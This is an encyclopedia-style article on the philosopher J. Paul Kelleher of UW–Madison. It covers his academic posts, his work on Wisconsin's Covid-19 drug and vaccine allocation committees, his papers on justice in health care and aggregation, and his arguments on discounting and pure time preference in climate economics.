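# J. Paul Kelleher: philosopher and bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison

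## Who is J. Paul Kelleher, and what posts has he held?

J. Paul Kelleher is a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he is a professor in the Department of Medical History and Bioethics. His early work was on justice in health care, and he is now known mainly for his work on the ethics of climate economics, including the book *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). The title is economists' term for the harm, measured in money, of emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

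Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and the life sciences. Some concern the care of individual patients, such as whether a doctor may refuse on grounds of conscience to treat a severely disabled newborn. Others concern whole populations, such as who should get a vaccine first when there are too few doses.

Welfare economics is the branch of economics that ranks outcomes and policies as better or worse. For example, a welfare economist might ask whether a carbon tax would make a country better off. The answer depends partly on how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Philosophers also work on this question because it is moral as well as technical.

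"Intertemporal" welfare economics evaluates policies whose effects fall at different times. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight than equal ones today, at a yearly rate. Small changes in the rate have large effects over long periods. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts for about $52,000 today at 3 percent a year, but about $370,000 at 1 percent. Carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be doing damage in a hundred years, so the choice of rate strongly affects estimates of how harmful a ton of it is.

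### Education and rank

Kelleher earned a BA in philosophy from Colgate University in 2001 and a PhD in philosophy from Cornell in 2008, according to *J. Paul Kelleher*, his department profile at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship in Harvard's Program in Ethics and Health. The Harvard Gazette's *Program in Ethics and Health fellows begin tenure* (2005), written when the first fellows arrived a few years before him, described the fellowship as two years of research on ethical issues in health care and public health. Kelleher went on to work on health at Wisconsin, though his university profiles do not give the date of his move there.

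By February 2019 he was an associate professor, with a second appointment in philosophy. He is now a professor. The department announced his promotion, and that of the historian Pablo Gómez, on 8 July 2025 in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Congratulations to Dr. Paul Kelleher and Dr. Pablo F. Gómez* (2025). The notice mentions his new book but not the date the promotion took effect.

His older title still appears in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *J. Paul Kelleher*, on the Energy Analysis and Policy program's site, *James Kelleher*, in the university's directory of experts, and *Paul Kelleher*, on its energy research site. March 2025 notices of his book also use the older title, but they predate the announcement. The department is more authoritative because it is his home unit and a dated notice supports its profile. UW Health's page for journalists, *Paul Kelleher*, also lists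 him as professor.

### A philosopher in a medical school

The department is part of Wisconsin's School of Medicine and Public Health and covers both history and ethics. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) lists among its programs one in the history of science, medicine and technology, a certificate in health and the humanities, and a Path of Distinction in Bioethics. The department also has a clinical ethics section and gives a prize for the best bioethics essay by a medical student. When the historian Richard Keller became chair, the school's dean, Robert Golden, spoke of advancing "both the science and the art of caring for people and populations" (UW School of Medicine and Public Health, *Richard Keller named chair of Medical History and Bioethics*).

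Kelleher teaches future doctors to reason about moral questions. Four of his courses count toward the Path of Distinction, a bioethics track for MD students: an introduction to bioethics, a topics course, a course on ethical issues in public health, and one on ethics and American health care policy. The introductory course teaches students how to analyze and construct ethical arguments.

He was still teaching it in the fall of 2026, according to UW Courses' *J KELLEHER*, an independent course listing. He also taught a course on transplant ethics that term, which the department runs jointly with surgery. The subject fits his interest in rationing, because there are too few organs and any rule for allocating them favors some patients over others. The listing also shows him supervising senior theses and graduate research in philosophy, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Philosophy, PhD*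 lists him as a professor in the doctoral program.

His other two affiliations, with the Nelson Institute for Environmental Studies and with Energy Analysis and Policy, reflect his turn to climate. His department now lists his interests as applied ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of economics, "as they bear on health policy and climate change policy". In the energy program's older profile, climate ethics and economics is the only listed interest that doesn't concern health.

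### Election to the Hastings Center

Kelleher became one of about 300 Hastings Center fellows worldwide, the UW School of Medicine and Public Health reported on 14 February 2019 (*Kelleher joins exclusive company as Hastings Center Fellow*). The center is a nonpartisan bioethics research institute in Garrison, New York, founded in 1969. A council of existing fellows elects people whose work has informed scholarship and public understanding of ethical issues in health, the life sciences and the environment. Academic bioethicists are the most obvious candidates, but lawyers, journalists, scientists and novelists are also eligible.

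The university's energy site dates the election to 2019, while Mike Titelbaum, then chair of the philosophy department, gave 2018 when he introduced Kelleher's lecture in PBS Wisconsin's *The Ethics of Vaccine Allocation*. Both could be right if the election was in late 2018 and the news came out in February 2019.

The fellowship is an honor from his peers, not a post. Susan Lederer, who then chaired his department and was herself a fellow, called it a sign of his "growing prominence in the field of bioethics". By then much of his effort had moved to climate, and he was writing a book on the ethics and economics of pricing carbon dioxide emissions in American policy.

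### Committee work during the Covid-19 pandemic

Kelleher continued to work on health policy, however. He sat on the ethics committee of University Hospital in Madison and chaired the advisory committee of University Health Services, the student health center. When the pandemic began, he joined the hospital's rapid response ethics committee, which gave guidance on who should get ventilators and intensive care beds if these ran short. He also served on two committees for the state of Wisconsin, which left a public record.

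Both belonged to the State Disaster Medical Advisory Committee, a standing body of 12 members that advises the state's health secretary on medical ethics during a declared emergency, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *State Disaster Medical Advisory Committee (SDMAC)*. In 2020 the health department expected to receive too few vaccines and drugs for everyone who needed them, so Andrea Palm, the secretary-designee, asked the committee for help. In her memo *Allocation of state procured vaccines and therapeutics*, she called for one subcommittee to set out ethical principles and two more to turn them into procedures, one for vaccines and one for treatments. She proposed Kelleher for the ethics subcommittee. He served on it and on the treatments subcommittee, but not on the one for vaccines.

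The ethics subcommittee had 16 members, including people from tribal health services, community clinics, a disability rights group and AARP, an organization for older people. On 1 October 2020 they tested their draft on hypothetical cases, discussed lotteries and voted to release it for public comment, according to the minutes in the Wisconsin State Disaster Medical Advisory Committee's *DRAFT Discussion and Action Items* (2020). They reviewed the comments on 27 October, according to the committee's minutes for that day. The committee published the result in December as the *Ethical Framework to Guide the Allocation of COVID-19 Therapeutics and Vaccines* (2020).

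The framework has six principles: the common good, unity, equity, respect for persons, fairness and reasonableness. Under the framework, officials should add up a person's risk factors instead of looking at each alone, and may send more doses to harder-hit areas. They could identify those areas with the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal measure built from 15 census variables such as poverty and crowded housing. High-risk health workers should come early in the order. For teachers, food workers and others in critical jobs, the subcommittee agreed only that priority "may be appropriate".

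The framework notes that its six principles can conflict, but it does not rank them. Kelleher explained one such conflict in his March 2021 lecture. Suppose you can save either two people from dying or 10,000 people from going blind for life. Saving the two would help those who would be worst off, while saving the 10,000 would do more good overall. An ethics document that Wisconsin had used since 2008 put both ideas into a single principle of fairness, and Kelleher argued that it would be better to separate them into a principle of fairness and a principle of the greater good. The 2020 framework has separate headings for the common good, equity and fairness, but the stated goal of the common good is to "fairly maximize benefits". This combines the two ideas again and leaves the trade-off to whoever applies the framework.

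#### Scarce drugs

The first big case in which the treatments subcommittee had to apply the principles was bamlanivimab, a laboratory-made antibody for patients with mild or moderate Covid-19. Federal regulators authorized it on 10 November 2020, and Wisconsin's initial share was 4,260 doses. According to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *COVID-19 Health Alert # 21* (2020), the state divided them among hospitals based on each county's burden of disease and its score on the vulnerability index.

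Scarcity was only part of the problem. At the 8 December meeting, members heard that the difficulties were more logistical than ethical, according to the Wisconsin State Disaster Medical Advisory Committee minutes. Some health systems had not managed to use the drug at all, and logistics were pushing hospitals to treat whoever came first so that doses did not go to waste. On 29 December, members discussed usage of 5 to 7 percent in their own health systems. They wanted the framework to define "first come, first served" and left the wording to Kelleher, the ethicist Alyson Capp and the neonatologist Steven Leuthner, according to that meeting's minutes.

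The Wisconsin State Disaster Medical Advisory Committee's *Ethical Framework for the Allocation of Therapeutic Drugs for Covid-19 in Wisconsin* defines "first come, first served" as treating the first eligible patients who appear until the supply is gone. The subcommittee objected that this can be unfair to people who, through no fault of their own, cannot seek care quickly or spend time arranging an appointment. If some patients could benefit more than others, it suggested sorting patients into tiers and holding a lottery within any tier where the drug runs out. If there is no known difference in benefit, it said a lottery among all eligible patients may be fairest. It allowed first come, first served when supply exceeds demand or when a treatment is very hard to administer, but warned that low demand may result from inequity, because some patients never hear that a treatment exists.

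That exception matters because the members had been hearing about unused doses, and a strict lottery is hard to defend if running it leaves drugs sitting in a refrigerator. In a July 2021 memo, the Wisconsin Department of Health Services (2021) told doctors that if supplies ran short, it might direct antibody drugs to areas of higher need, following the principles of the committee's bamlanivimab framework.

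#### Vaccines

Kelleher was both an adviser on vaccines and an outside critic. He and two other bioethicists sent a comment to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, whose plan for distributing vaccines gave early priority to people with certain medical conditions. They pointed out that people without affordable health care often have no diagnosis to show, and proposed giving priority to vulnerable places and seeking out their residents. The National Academies did not adopt the idea.

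He made a related complaint about the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the expert panel that recommends vaccine schedules for the country. In November 2020 the panel compared essential workers, adults with high-risk conditions and people aged 65 or over, scoring each group with plus signs on science, feasibility and ethics. Its modeling had found only small differences in deaths prevented, so the ethics scores mattered a lot. The panel observed that patients with high-risk conditions who had little access to health care would need special outreach, and it scored the high-risk group lower on justice and health equity. Kelleher thought this was backwards, because the need for outreach came from an unjust barrier and the panel had treated that barrier as a reason to make the same people wait.

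He judged Wisconsin's own vaccine subcommittee "much more sophisticated". It put people aged 70 and over in the second phase, along with residents of shelters and prisons, people in certain state programs for frail elders and adults with disabilities, and various frontline workers. The state accepted the plan but lowered the age to 65, as the outgoing Trump administration had asked, and moved educators and child care workers to the front of the phase. Kelleher objected that the lower age delayed everyone later in the line. Many younger people at very high medical risk, some in the most vulnerable neighborhoods, had to wait until 22 March 2021.

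His criticism of the ethics scores is convincing, since the panel never explained them. His case against using age is less complete, because he chose to skip the panel's discussion of feasibility in the lecture, and that is where an age rule does best. A birth date is easy to check, and the panel expected older people to be somewhat easier to reach than the other two groups.

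## What has he argued about health, justice and well-being?

Years before the pandemic, Kelleher wrote about what a society owes people who are ill and whom it should help when it cannot help everyone. His committees would later face the same questions. He published most of this work between 2013 and 2016.

### Charity or justice?

In *Beneficence, Justice, and Health Care* (2014), Kelleher asks why a society must promote its members' health as well as protect them from harm by others. Philosophers call acting for another person's good "beneficence". On the usual view, a duty to help leaves the helper a lot of freedom, so someone who gives to one charity and not another has wronged nobody. A duty of justice is stricter, because a particular person has a right to demand what it requires.

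The difference matters for health policy. In 1984 the philosopher Allen Buchanan found no sound principle of justice that would guarantee everyone a decent minimum of health care. He still defended a legal guarantee, partly because he thought the state may enforce charity. According to *Just health care*, an article about a presidential commission's report on access to care, a duty of charity is much weaker than a duty of justice and fits awkwardly with national health programs. If need is the only reason to treat people, it is also a reason to help the many people abroad who need it more, and Buchanan could give only practical reasons for spending the money at home.

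Kelleher agrees that society's duty to promote health is a duty of beneficence, but he argues that it is also a duty of justice. He starts from special relationships, such as the one that gives a child a claim on her parent's help. If we discovered a billion intelligent creatures on Venus, they would have no such claim on us, even if we had good reason to help them. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress call help directed at particular people "specific" beneficence and help directed at everyone "general" beneficence. Kelleher adds that only the specific kind comes with claims. John Stuart Mill held that a duty is one of justice when some individual can claim its performance as a right, so duties of specific beneficence seem to be duties of justice.

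Buchanan accepted that soldiers wounded in combat have a special right to care. Kelleher then argues that society owes active concern to every soldier, including those who never see combat, because they are all prepared to risk their lives for it.

Extending this to everyone else is harder. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a government that taxes and jails people, and expects them to obey, must show each of them equal concern. Kelleher replies that this argument assumes the duty it is meant to prove. He prefers an argument from the philosopher Richard W. Miller. Everyone in a modern economy benefits from central banks, patents and settled rules about contracts and property. The rules have to be specific, so many people will dislike whichever version is chosen, yet they continue to live under it. Citizens who rely on each other's loyalty in this way owe one another special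 concern for their needs. Because health matters so much to how people's lives go, that concern must extend to health care.

One objection is that if people are owed concern in return for cooperating, those who contribute more should get more. Kelleher answers that wages are a poor measure of contribution, because prosperity depends on nearly everyone's compliance and low earners often bear heavier strains. Past injustice also limits what some people can contribute, and it would be wrong to disadvantage them again because of it. He concedes that people with profound cognitive disabilities may be mostly unable to contribute, and suggests that other principles might cover them. This is a serious gap in a theory of health care, since many of them need a great deal of care. He also argues that imposing laws on people calls for concern about their lives, which could help here, but he develops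 this point much less than the argument from loyalty.

#### What follows for policy

Kelleher imagines a free market in health insurance in a society that has already made incomes fair. People with cancer or diabetes would still face very high premiums. He argues that allowing this shows too little concern for them, and that the state must step in. It could require insurers to accept everyone, stop them from charging sick people more, make insurance compulsory or subsidize it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 relied on such measures, though he does not think they are the only way to achieve universal coverage.

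Kelleher has also argued that the rich, rather than the healthy, should bear the costs of illness. The philosopher Paul Menzel had proposed that the well and the ill share these costs equally. Kelleher argues that if Steve Jobs had been uninsured when he was ill, it would have been odd to ask a healthy 35-year-old earning $15,000 a year to help pay for Jobs's treatment.

Kelleher admits that the argument does not settle how much care people can demand. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Robert Audi, who says that justice requires a democracy to hold regular elections but does not fix the interval between them. This is a good answer to Buchanan, who thought vagueness was a mark of charity. It is less useful for rationing, where patients want to know whether they will get a particular treatment. Kelleher says they have a claim to society's concern but not to specific amounts of its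 resources.

### Resources or capabilities?

Suppose two people have equal incomes, but one cannot use her legs and has to spend part of her money on getting around. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used a case like this to argue that we should assess justice by comparing people's "capabilities", meaning what they can do and be. "Resourcists", such as the philosopher Thomas Pogge, compare money and other external goods, so they count the two people as equally advantaged.

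In *Capabilities versus Resources* (published online in 2013 and in print in 2015), Kelleher defends capabilities but finds the usual arguments for them inconclusive. Pogge can agree that the disabled woman is worse off, and even that others have a strong moral duty to help her. He denies only that this is a duty of justice. The two sides may therefore agree about what matters in a human life but disagree about what people can demand from one another.

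Another common argument is that justice should be concerned with ends, while resources are only means. Kelleher answers by changing Sen's story about three children and a flute so that the children made the flute together over many months. Only one of them can play it, and another has no other toys. It still seems fair to share the flute equally because they all helped to make it. Pogge thinks of social justice in a similar way, as a fair division of what people produce together.

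Pogge also complains that capability theorists rarely say who must pay. Some disabilities are extremely expensive to offset and others cannot be fully offset, so a promise to bring everyone up to a set level could be limitless. Kelleher agrees that this needs an answer and proposes "supply-side sufficientarianism", the view that justice requires enough concern for certain shortfalls in capability but does not always require eliminating them. A society could therefore owe the disabled woman a serious response to her lack of mobility while also weighing other demands on its money. He points out that Pogge's own work on human rights allows for something similar, since it treats some rights to aid as less stringent than others.

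The strongest objection is that "enough concern" is too vague. The state can force people to carry out duties of justice, so taxpayers may reasonably ask how much they owe and why. A government could spend almost nothing on wheelchairs and claim it had shown enough concern. Kelleher responds that there is no sharp line between the risks of driving sober and driving drunk either, yet laws against drunk driving are still a matter of justice. This defeats a demand for perfect precision, but it does less to answer the worry about cost, because people mostly agree that drunk driving is too dangerous and agree much less about how much to spend on a severe disability.

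The paper also proves less than its opening example might suggest. Kelleher discusses one capability in detail, the educated autonomy that people need to take part in democracy, and says that each other capability needs its own defense. He explains how mobility could be a matter of justice but doesn't establish that it is. His argument for equal concern among citizens might provide the missing defense.

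### Equality in health

He returned to that argument in *Health Inequalities and Relational Egalitarianism*, a chapter he drafted in 2015 and published in 2016. Many philosophers who write about health inequality are "luck egalitarians", who think that inequalities are unjust unless they result from people's responsible choices. Kelleher is not attracted to this view. He doubts that equality in itself gives us any reason to object to a policy that lowers death rates in every social group but widens the gaps between them, since such a policy makes nobody worse off.

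He would base equality on relationships instead, and he combines several versions of this idea. Equal treatment requires a fair division of the benefits and burdens that society creates. Equal concern requires attention to people's needs even when society did not cause them. Social equality requires that people deal with each other without stigma or domination.

His example is tooth decay among the children of Latino farmworkers in California, which Sarah Horton and Judith Barker had studied. The state's dental program paid so little that only five dentists within 50 miles of Mendota, an area of about 800,000 people, would see children under five enrolled in it. Kelleher suggests that the families' poor access to care would be wrong under equal treatment, and that under equal concern the children's pain would itself be a reason to act. He sees social equality as most relevant to the stigma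 of damaged teeth.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve also accepts a form of social equality, but he combines it with luck egalitarianism. He can therefore say that unchosen bad health is unfair even when it does not threaten anyone's status as an equal citizen. Kelleher can support helping people in that situation, but he would do so out of concern for their needs, not because their bad luck is unfair.

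### Many small benefits against one large one

Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which count years of life but give less weight to years in poor health. In *Efficiency and Equity in Health*, an encyclopedia chapter from 2014, Kelleher describes problems with simply maximizing QALYs. A health system that did this would save people without disabilities before disabled people, because each year of life saved would score higher. On a scale where 1.0 is full health, it would give equal priority to raising one person from 0.3 to 0.5 and another from 0.8 to 1.0, though many people would help the worse-off person first. And if one group could benefit slightly more than another, that group would get all the treatment.

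Small benefits to many people can also outweigh a large benefit to a few. In 1990, a draft priority list in Oregon ranked some dental treatments above appendectomies. When Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 people how many cases of mild hand pain would equal ten cases of appendicitis, 17 said no finite number would. However, few people think numbers never matter. Kelleher finds it clear that we should prevent 10,000 cases of paraplegia rather than save one life.

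Some philosophers hold that smaller harms can add up to outweigh a larger one only if they are "relevant" to it. They count paraplegia as relevant to death but not a headache, so no number of headaches could outweigh a death. In *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* (2014), Kelleher tries to strengthen this view by answering objections to it.

The hardest objection he develops himself involves an island of 300,000,001 people. You have one dose of medicine. You can use it to cure the one person who is dying of a disease, or divide it among the others and cut each person's chance of dying of it from five in 10 million to four in 10 million. Dividing it would prevent about 30 deaths, but it would reduce each person's risk by only about the risk of an average American car trip. Kelleher stipulates that they would value this no more than curing a short headache. He thinks it is permissible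 to divide the dose, and perhaps required. But then 300 million very weak claims to help can outweigh one very strong claim, and it is unclear why claims to have headaches cured could not do the same.

Kelleher rejects the reply that the 30 people who would otherwise die already have strong claims, although nobody knows who they are. In another case he describes, Alice has a 99 percent chance of dying, we cure someone else's headache instead of helping her, and she survives by luck. If claims depended on what actually happens, Alice would never have had one, which is hard to believe.

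His solution is to set claims aside when deciding whom to help and to look at the kind of good an action produces. On this view, preventing thirty deaths can outweigh preventing one, but no number of cured headaches can. He admits that this still rests on intuition, but adds that anyone who would let a person die to cure headaches seems to care more about benefits than about people.

This is compatible with his view that claims make health care a matter of justice, as long as people have a claim to equal concern that does not settle whom to help first. In his example, a mother knows that one of her five children is dying and that two of the other four will die too. If she can save either the first child or the other two, she may save the two while loving all five equally.

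Philosophers still disagree about relevance. Alastair Norcross objected that it can make an acceptable choice wrong merely because another option disappears. Kelleher compares this to betting on three Scrabble players, each of whom always beats one of the others and loses to the other. If one drops out, the best bet can change. The analogy makes such shifts look less odd, but it does not provide a rule for choices among three or more options. In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Kirsten Mann argued that attempts to extend the view to these choices had failed, and she proposed a new extension. In *The Relevance View* (2021), she defended the view against Patrick Tomlin's separate charge that it is internally inconsistent.

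#### Prevention and rescue

Kelleher discusses a practical counterpart to the island case in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (2013). The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that many deaths occur among the large number of people at fairly low risk. Slightly reducing everyone's risk, for example with seatbelt laws or cleaner air, can therefore save more lives than treating the few people in greatest danger. Kelleher argues that the small benefit to each person does not weaken the case for such measures.

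He asks us to imagine two automated firing squads. One will kill the only prisoner in front of it, and the other will kill one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. If we can stop only one squad, he sees no moral reason to choose one over the other. He concludes that we should choose prevention over rescue when it would save more lives for the same money.

He also considers whether healthy people should reduce their own small risks, leaving public money for those who cannot help themselves. One problem is that many patients who now need rescue could have reduced their own risks earlier. Another is that an individual can reasonably forgo a tiny reduction in risk, even when the total effect on the population would be large.

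The firing squad example strongly supports the view that concentrated risk does not deserve priority. It is less useful for thinking about time and uncertainty, because both squads threaten someone now and each is sure to kill. The deaths that prevention avoids may be decades away and much harder to predict. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014), S. D. John found that a theory called ex-ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not in all.

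### What a measure of well-being leaves out

Kelleher's encyclopedia chapter considers several ways for health economists to decide what counts as a benefit before they add benefits up. If the measure is satisfaction with life, curing Dickens's Tiny Tim might count for little, because he is already cheerful. Economists more often ask whether people get what they prefer. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them, or prefer a policy because it helps someone else. They may also come to expect very little after years of deprivation. A measure of capabilities would count Tiny Tim's lost opportunities however he felt about them, but someone would have to decide which opportunities matter and how to measure them.

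These problems also seem to arise in climate economics, though Kelleher does not make that connection in the chapter. The social cost of carbon expresses harm as a sum of money, which does not show who bears the loss or how it affects their life. A ton of carbon dioxide also resembles Rose's small risks, since it does a little harm to a great many people. Economists have to decide how to add up those harms, and whether a loss should count for more when it falls on someone poor.

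Health economists and climate economists both use social welfare functions, which are formulas that score outcomes so that they can be ranked. These formulas can give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. In health, Kelleher suggests that economists might do better to rank policies by total QALYs and let policymakers decide when to depart from the ranking for the sake of fairness. Separating the ranking from judgments about fairness would be harder in climate economics, because the weight economists give to distant harms has such a large effect on the total.

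## How did he come to write on discounting, and what did he argue in 2017?

Kelleher first wrote about how much weight to give distant harms in *Energy Policy and the Social Discount Rate* (2012), before most of his health papers appeared. This six-page commentary introduced the ethics of discounting to readers without technical training. He pointed out that economists had argued about discount rates for nuclear power and water projects before they studied climate change. Reactors and dams also have effects that last for decades or longer, so the rate affects how much concern a society shows for people in the future.

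Kelleher cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had made the classic case against discounting for time. In *Energy policy and the further future* (1983), Parfit argued that distance in time makes no moral difference in itself. Later events are often less certain and later people may be richer, but he thought we should allow for these facts directly. If a harm might not happen, he thought we should discount it for being unlikely, whenever it would occur. Another argument for discounting is that money invested now will grow. Parfit thought this justified discounting money, which people can reinvest, but not health or the quality of the environment.

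It is not clear why Kelleher took up discounting. In remarks that the blogger Marshal Zeringue published as *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social Cost of Carbon"* (2025), he recommended the preface of his book to readers interested in its motivations and aims, but he did not say what had first drawn him to discounting. His work on health raised similar questions about how to add up benefits to different people, but it may or may not have led him to climate.

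Three years after the commentary, he published *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?* (2015), a response to the Oxford philosopher John Broome, who had argued that the world could deal with climate change without anyone making a sacrifice. Broome reasoned that emissions are inefficient because emitters don't pay for the harm they do, and that removing an inefficiency creates a gain that people can share. For example, the present generation could cut emissions and make up for the cost by leaving its descendants fewer buildings and machines.

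Kelleher argues that this is unsound, mainly because of what Parfit called the nonidentity effect. A large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so it eventually changes who is born. We cannot say that the policy makes those people better off than they would have been, because without it they would not have existed. But he thinks the same effect supports a more philosophical route to a solution without sacrifice, and he joins Broome in asking economists and policymakers to pursue one.

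### A review of *Climate Change Justice*

Kelleher returned to discounting in a 2016 review, *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*. Posner and Weisbach argue that a climate treaty is feasible only if every nation believes the treaty will make it better off. They add that such a treaty would be "optimal", meaning it would cut emissions until the cost of cutting a little more equaled the benefit. Such a treaty could require Bangladesh, which is poor and very exposed to climate change, to pay the United States.

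Kelleher thinks this sort of optimality has little ethical appeal. Its guarantee that some deal would benefit everyone holds only if economists measure harms by what people would pay to avoid them or accept as compensation for them. Poor people cannot pay much, however badly they will suffer. If economists instead counted years lost to illness and disability, the guarantee would no longer hold.

In the book's chapter on discounting, Posner and Weisbach consider a trillion dollars of climate damage a century from now. At a discount rate of 7 percent, it would be worth spending only a little over $1 billion today to prevent it. They agree with those they call "ethicists" that this can be seriously unjust, but also with the "positivists" that governments must consider what else they could do with the money. At a 5 percent return, $7.60 invested today would grow to $1,000 in a century, so a project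 that spent $50 to provide the same $1,000 would look wasteful. They therefore propose that governments first decide on ethical grounds how much to leave each generation, and then use market interest rates to find the cheapest way of providing it.

Part of Kelleher's complaint is that the economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues had already distinguished discount rates based on ethics from rates based on markets, in a 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They had also insisted that people who choose the rate on ethical grounds must still take account of displaced investments. Kelleher suggests that economists can do this by estimating how much consumption people would lose from the displacement and counting that loss as a cost of the project, without changing the discount rate.

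His more important objection is that the chapter on discounting does not fit with the rest of the book. Posner and Weisbach want to give future generations an ethically proper share, but they also want a treaty that every nation accepts in its own interest. The objection seems logically sound to me, because governments negotiate on behalf of people alive now and could all accept a treaty that left later generations too little.

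### The Ramsey formula

The 2017 article is about one term in a formula that economists commonly use to set discount rates. It is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928:

δ = ηg + ρ

The consumption discount rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which the weight given to future consumption falls. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the weight given to future well-being itself falls.

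Suppose a climate policy will give people an extra $1,000 of consumption in 100 years. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, they will be about seven times as rich as we are. When η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, so the $1,000 would do them about as much good as $138 would do us. This step gives everyone's well-being equal weight and reduces the value of the money only because richer people need it less.

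Pure time preference reduces the value further. If ρ is 0.1 percent, well-being a century from now gets about 90 percent of the weight of well-being today, but if ρ is 1.5 percent, it gets less than a quarter. The table shows how this and other changes affect the value of the $1,000.

| η | g | ρ | δ | Value today of $1,000 in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% | about $125 |
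| 1 | 2% | 1.5% | 3.5% | about $32 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 4.1% | about $18 |
| 1 | −1% | 0.1% | −0.9% | about $2,470 |

The two values of ρ come from a well-known dispute between Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government and used 0.1 percent, and the American economist William Nordhaus, who used 1.5 percent. They disagreed about how fast to cut emissions, mostly because of their different views on discounting. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives both figures in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, whose title uses δ for what Kelleher calls ρ.

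The third row shows that someone who cares equally about all generations can still discount heavily if they expect growth and think extra money matters much less to the rich. In the fourth row, people get poorer over time, so a dollar is worth more to future people than to us and the discount rate is negative.

The formula leaves a lot out. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, explains that the standard framework treats everyone alive at a given time as equally well off. She calls this simplification "far from innocuous". It matters for climate change because many of the people who will be harmed most live in poor countries. Economists also have to express effects on health and nature as amounts of consumption. Christian Tarsney points out in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* that this simplifies difficult questions about how much those effects matter.

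### What are economists ranking?

In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* (2017), Kelleher asks whether economists can defend a positive rate of pure time preference (ρ). He considers economists who list how well off each person would be in each possible future and then rank the futures with a social welfare function.

Most moral philosophers think ρ should be zero. John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, saw no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney, who also rejects utilitarianism, argues that being born later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Mogensen points out that many people outside "the British utilitarian tradition" share Stern's impartiality, which Nordhaus had dismissed as a product of that tradition.

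Kelleher replies that this standard objection attributes to economists a view they need not hold. Philosophers since Rawls have assumed that a social welfare function ranks futures by how good they are from an impartial point of view. Ramsey did use his mathematics this way because he assumed a utilitarian moral theory. Later economists kept the mathematics without having to accept utilitarianism. They may instead be ranking futures in a way that allows for other moral considerations, such as how much a generation may favor its own interests. Kelleher uses the term "evaluative scope" for the range of considerations that a ranking takes into account.

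Suppose one policy would give 100 units of well-being to people alive today, and another would give 120 units to people living a century from now. An impartial ranking puts the second policy higher. But most of us think that a parent may help her own child even when she could help a stranger slightly more. Philosophers call her reason "agent-relative" because it depends on her relationship to the child, so a passerby would not share it. "Agent-neutral" reasons are the same for everyone. An economist who includes agent-relative reasons could agree that the second policy does more good but still rank the first higher, since with ρ at 1.5 percent the 120 units count as only 27.

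The evaluative scope of a ranking therefore affects which values of ρ are defensible. Caney's argument looks strong if the ranking covers only impartial goodness. But if the ranking covers everything that bears on what the present generation should do, opponents of a positive ρ must also show that the present generation may not favor itself or the people close to it.

#### Discounting for the risk of extinction

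An economist can also use a positive ρ without caring less about people merely because they live later. Stern rejects caring less about later people as ethically indefensible, and his 0.1 percent allows for the risk that humanity dies out. At that yearly risk, there is about a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive in a century to benefit from a policy. In the example above, the 120 units would count as about 109, so the policy that helps future people would still come first.

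Parfit would prefer to deal with this risk separately, and he has a point, because a constant rate is accurate only if the risk is the same every year. If the danger of extinction is mostly in the next century, a constant rate discounts the following centuries too much. But this is a criticism of how Stern estimates a probability, and it does not show that he is unfair to future people.

#### How far the argument goes

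After considering further objections, Kelleher concludes that pure time preference "might still be defensible under certain circumstances". I think his argument supports nothing stronger than this cautious verdict. A ranking with a wider scope leaves room for reasons to favor the present, but someone still has to provide them. Economists who use 1.5 percent would need to say which relationship or permission justifies it, and why our concern should shrink at that rate.

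### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen tries to provide such a reason. He agrees with Kelleher that philosophers were wrong to assume that a social welfare function must be impartial, and he defends what he calls "discounting for kinship". People may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about later descendants. Since more distant relatives usually live later, a positive ρ could roughly represent this preference. Several economists had raised the idea, including Arrow, Thomas Schelling and Stern, who thought it was the only ethical argument for a positive rate with any force.

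Mogensen can use this idea to answer Caney. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have lower moral status. In the same way, we could care more about the next generation without regarding later people as less important in themselves.

Parfit had raised two problems with using kinship to justify a standard discount rate. One is that special relationships do not seem to matter when we inflict grave harms. I may spend more on my daughter's education than on a stranger's, but I may not poison a stranger to benefit my daughter. If climate change is a grave harm that we inflict on future people, kinship may be no excuse for discounting it.

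Mogensen gives two replies. The first uses the nonidentity effect again. Our choices affect who is born, so on some accounts we do not harm people who would otherwise never have existed. The second is that relationships do affect the ethics of harm. Many people think it is permissible to save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one, but you would have a much stronger reason not to divert it if that one person were your own child.

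I find the trolley reply only partly convincing. It shows that we may have an extra reason not to harm people close to us, but not that our ordinary reasons not to harm strangers are weak. A discount rate of 1.5 percent makes those ordinary reasons very weak over long periods.

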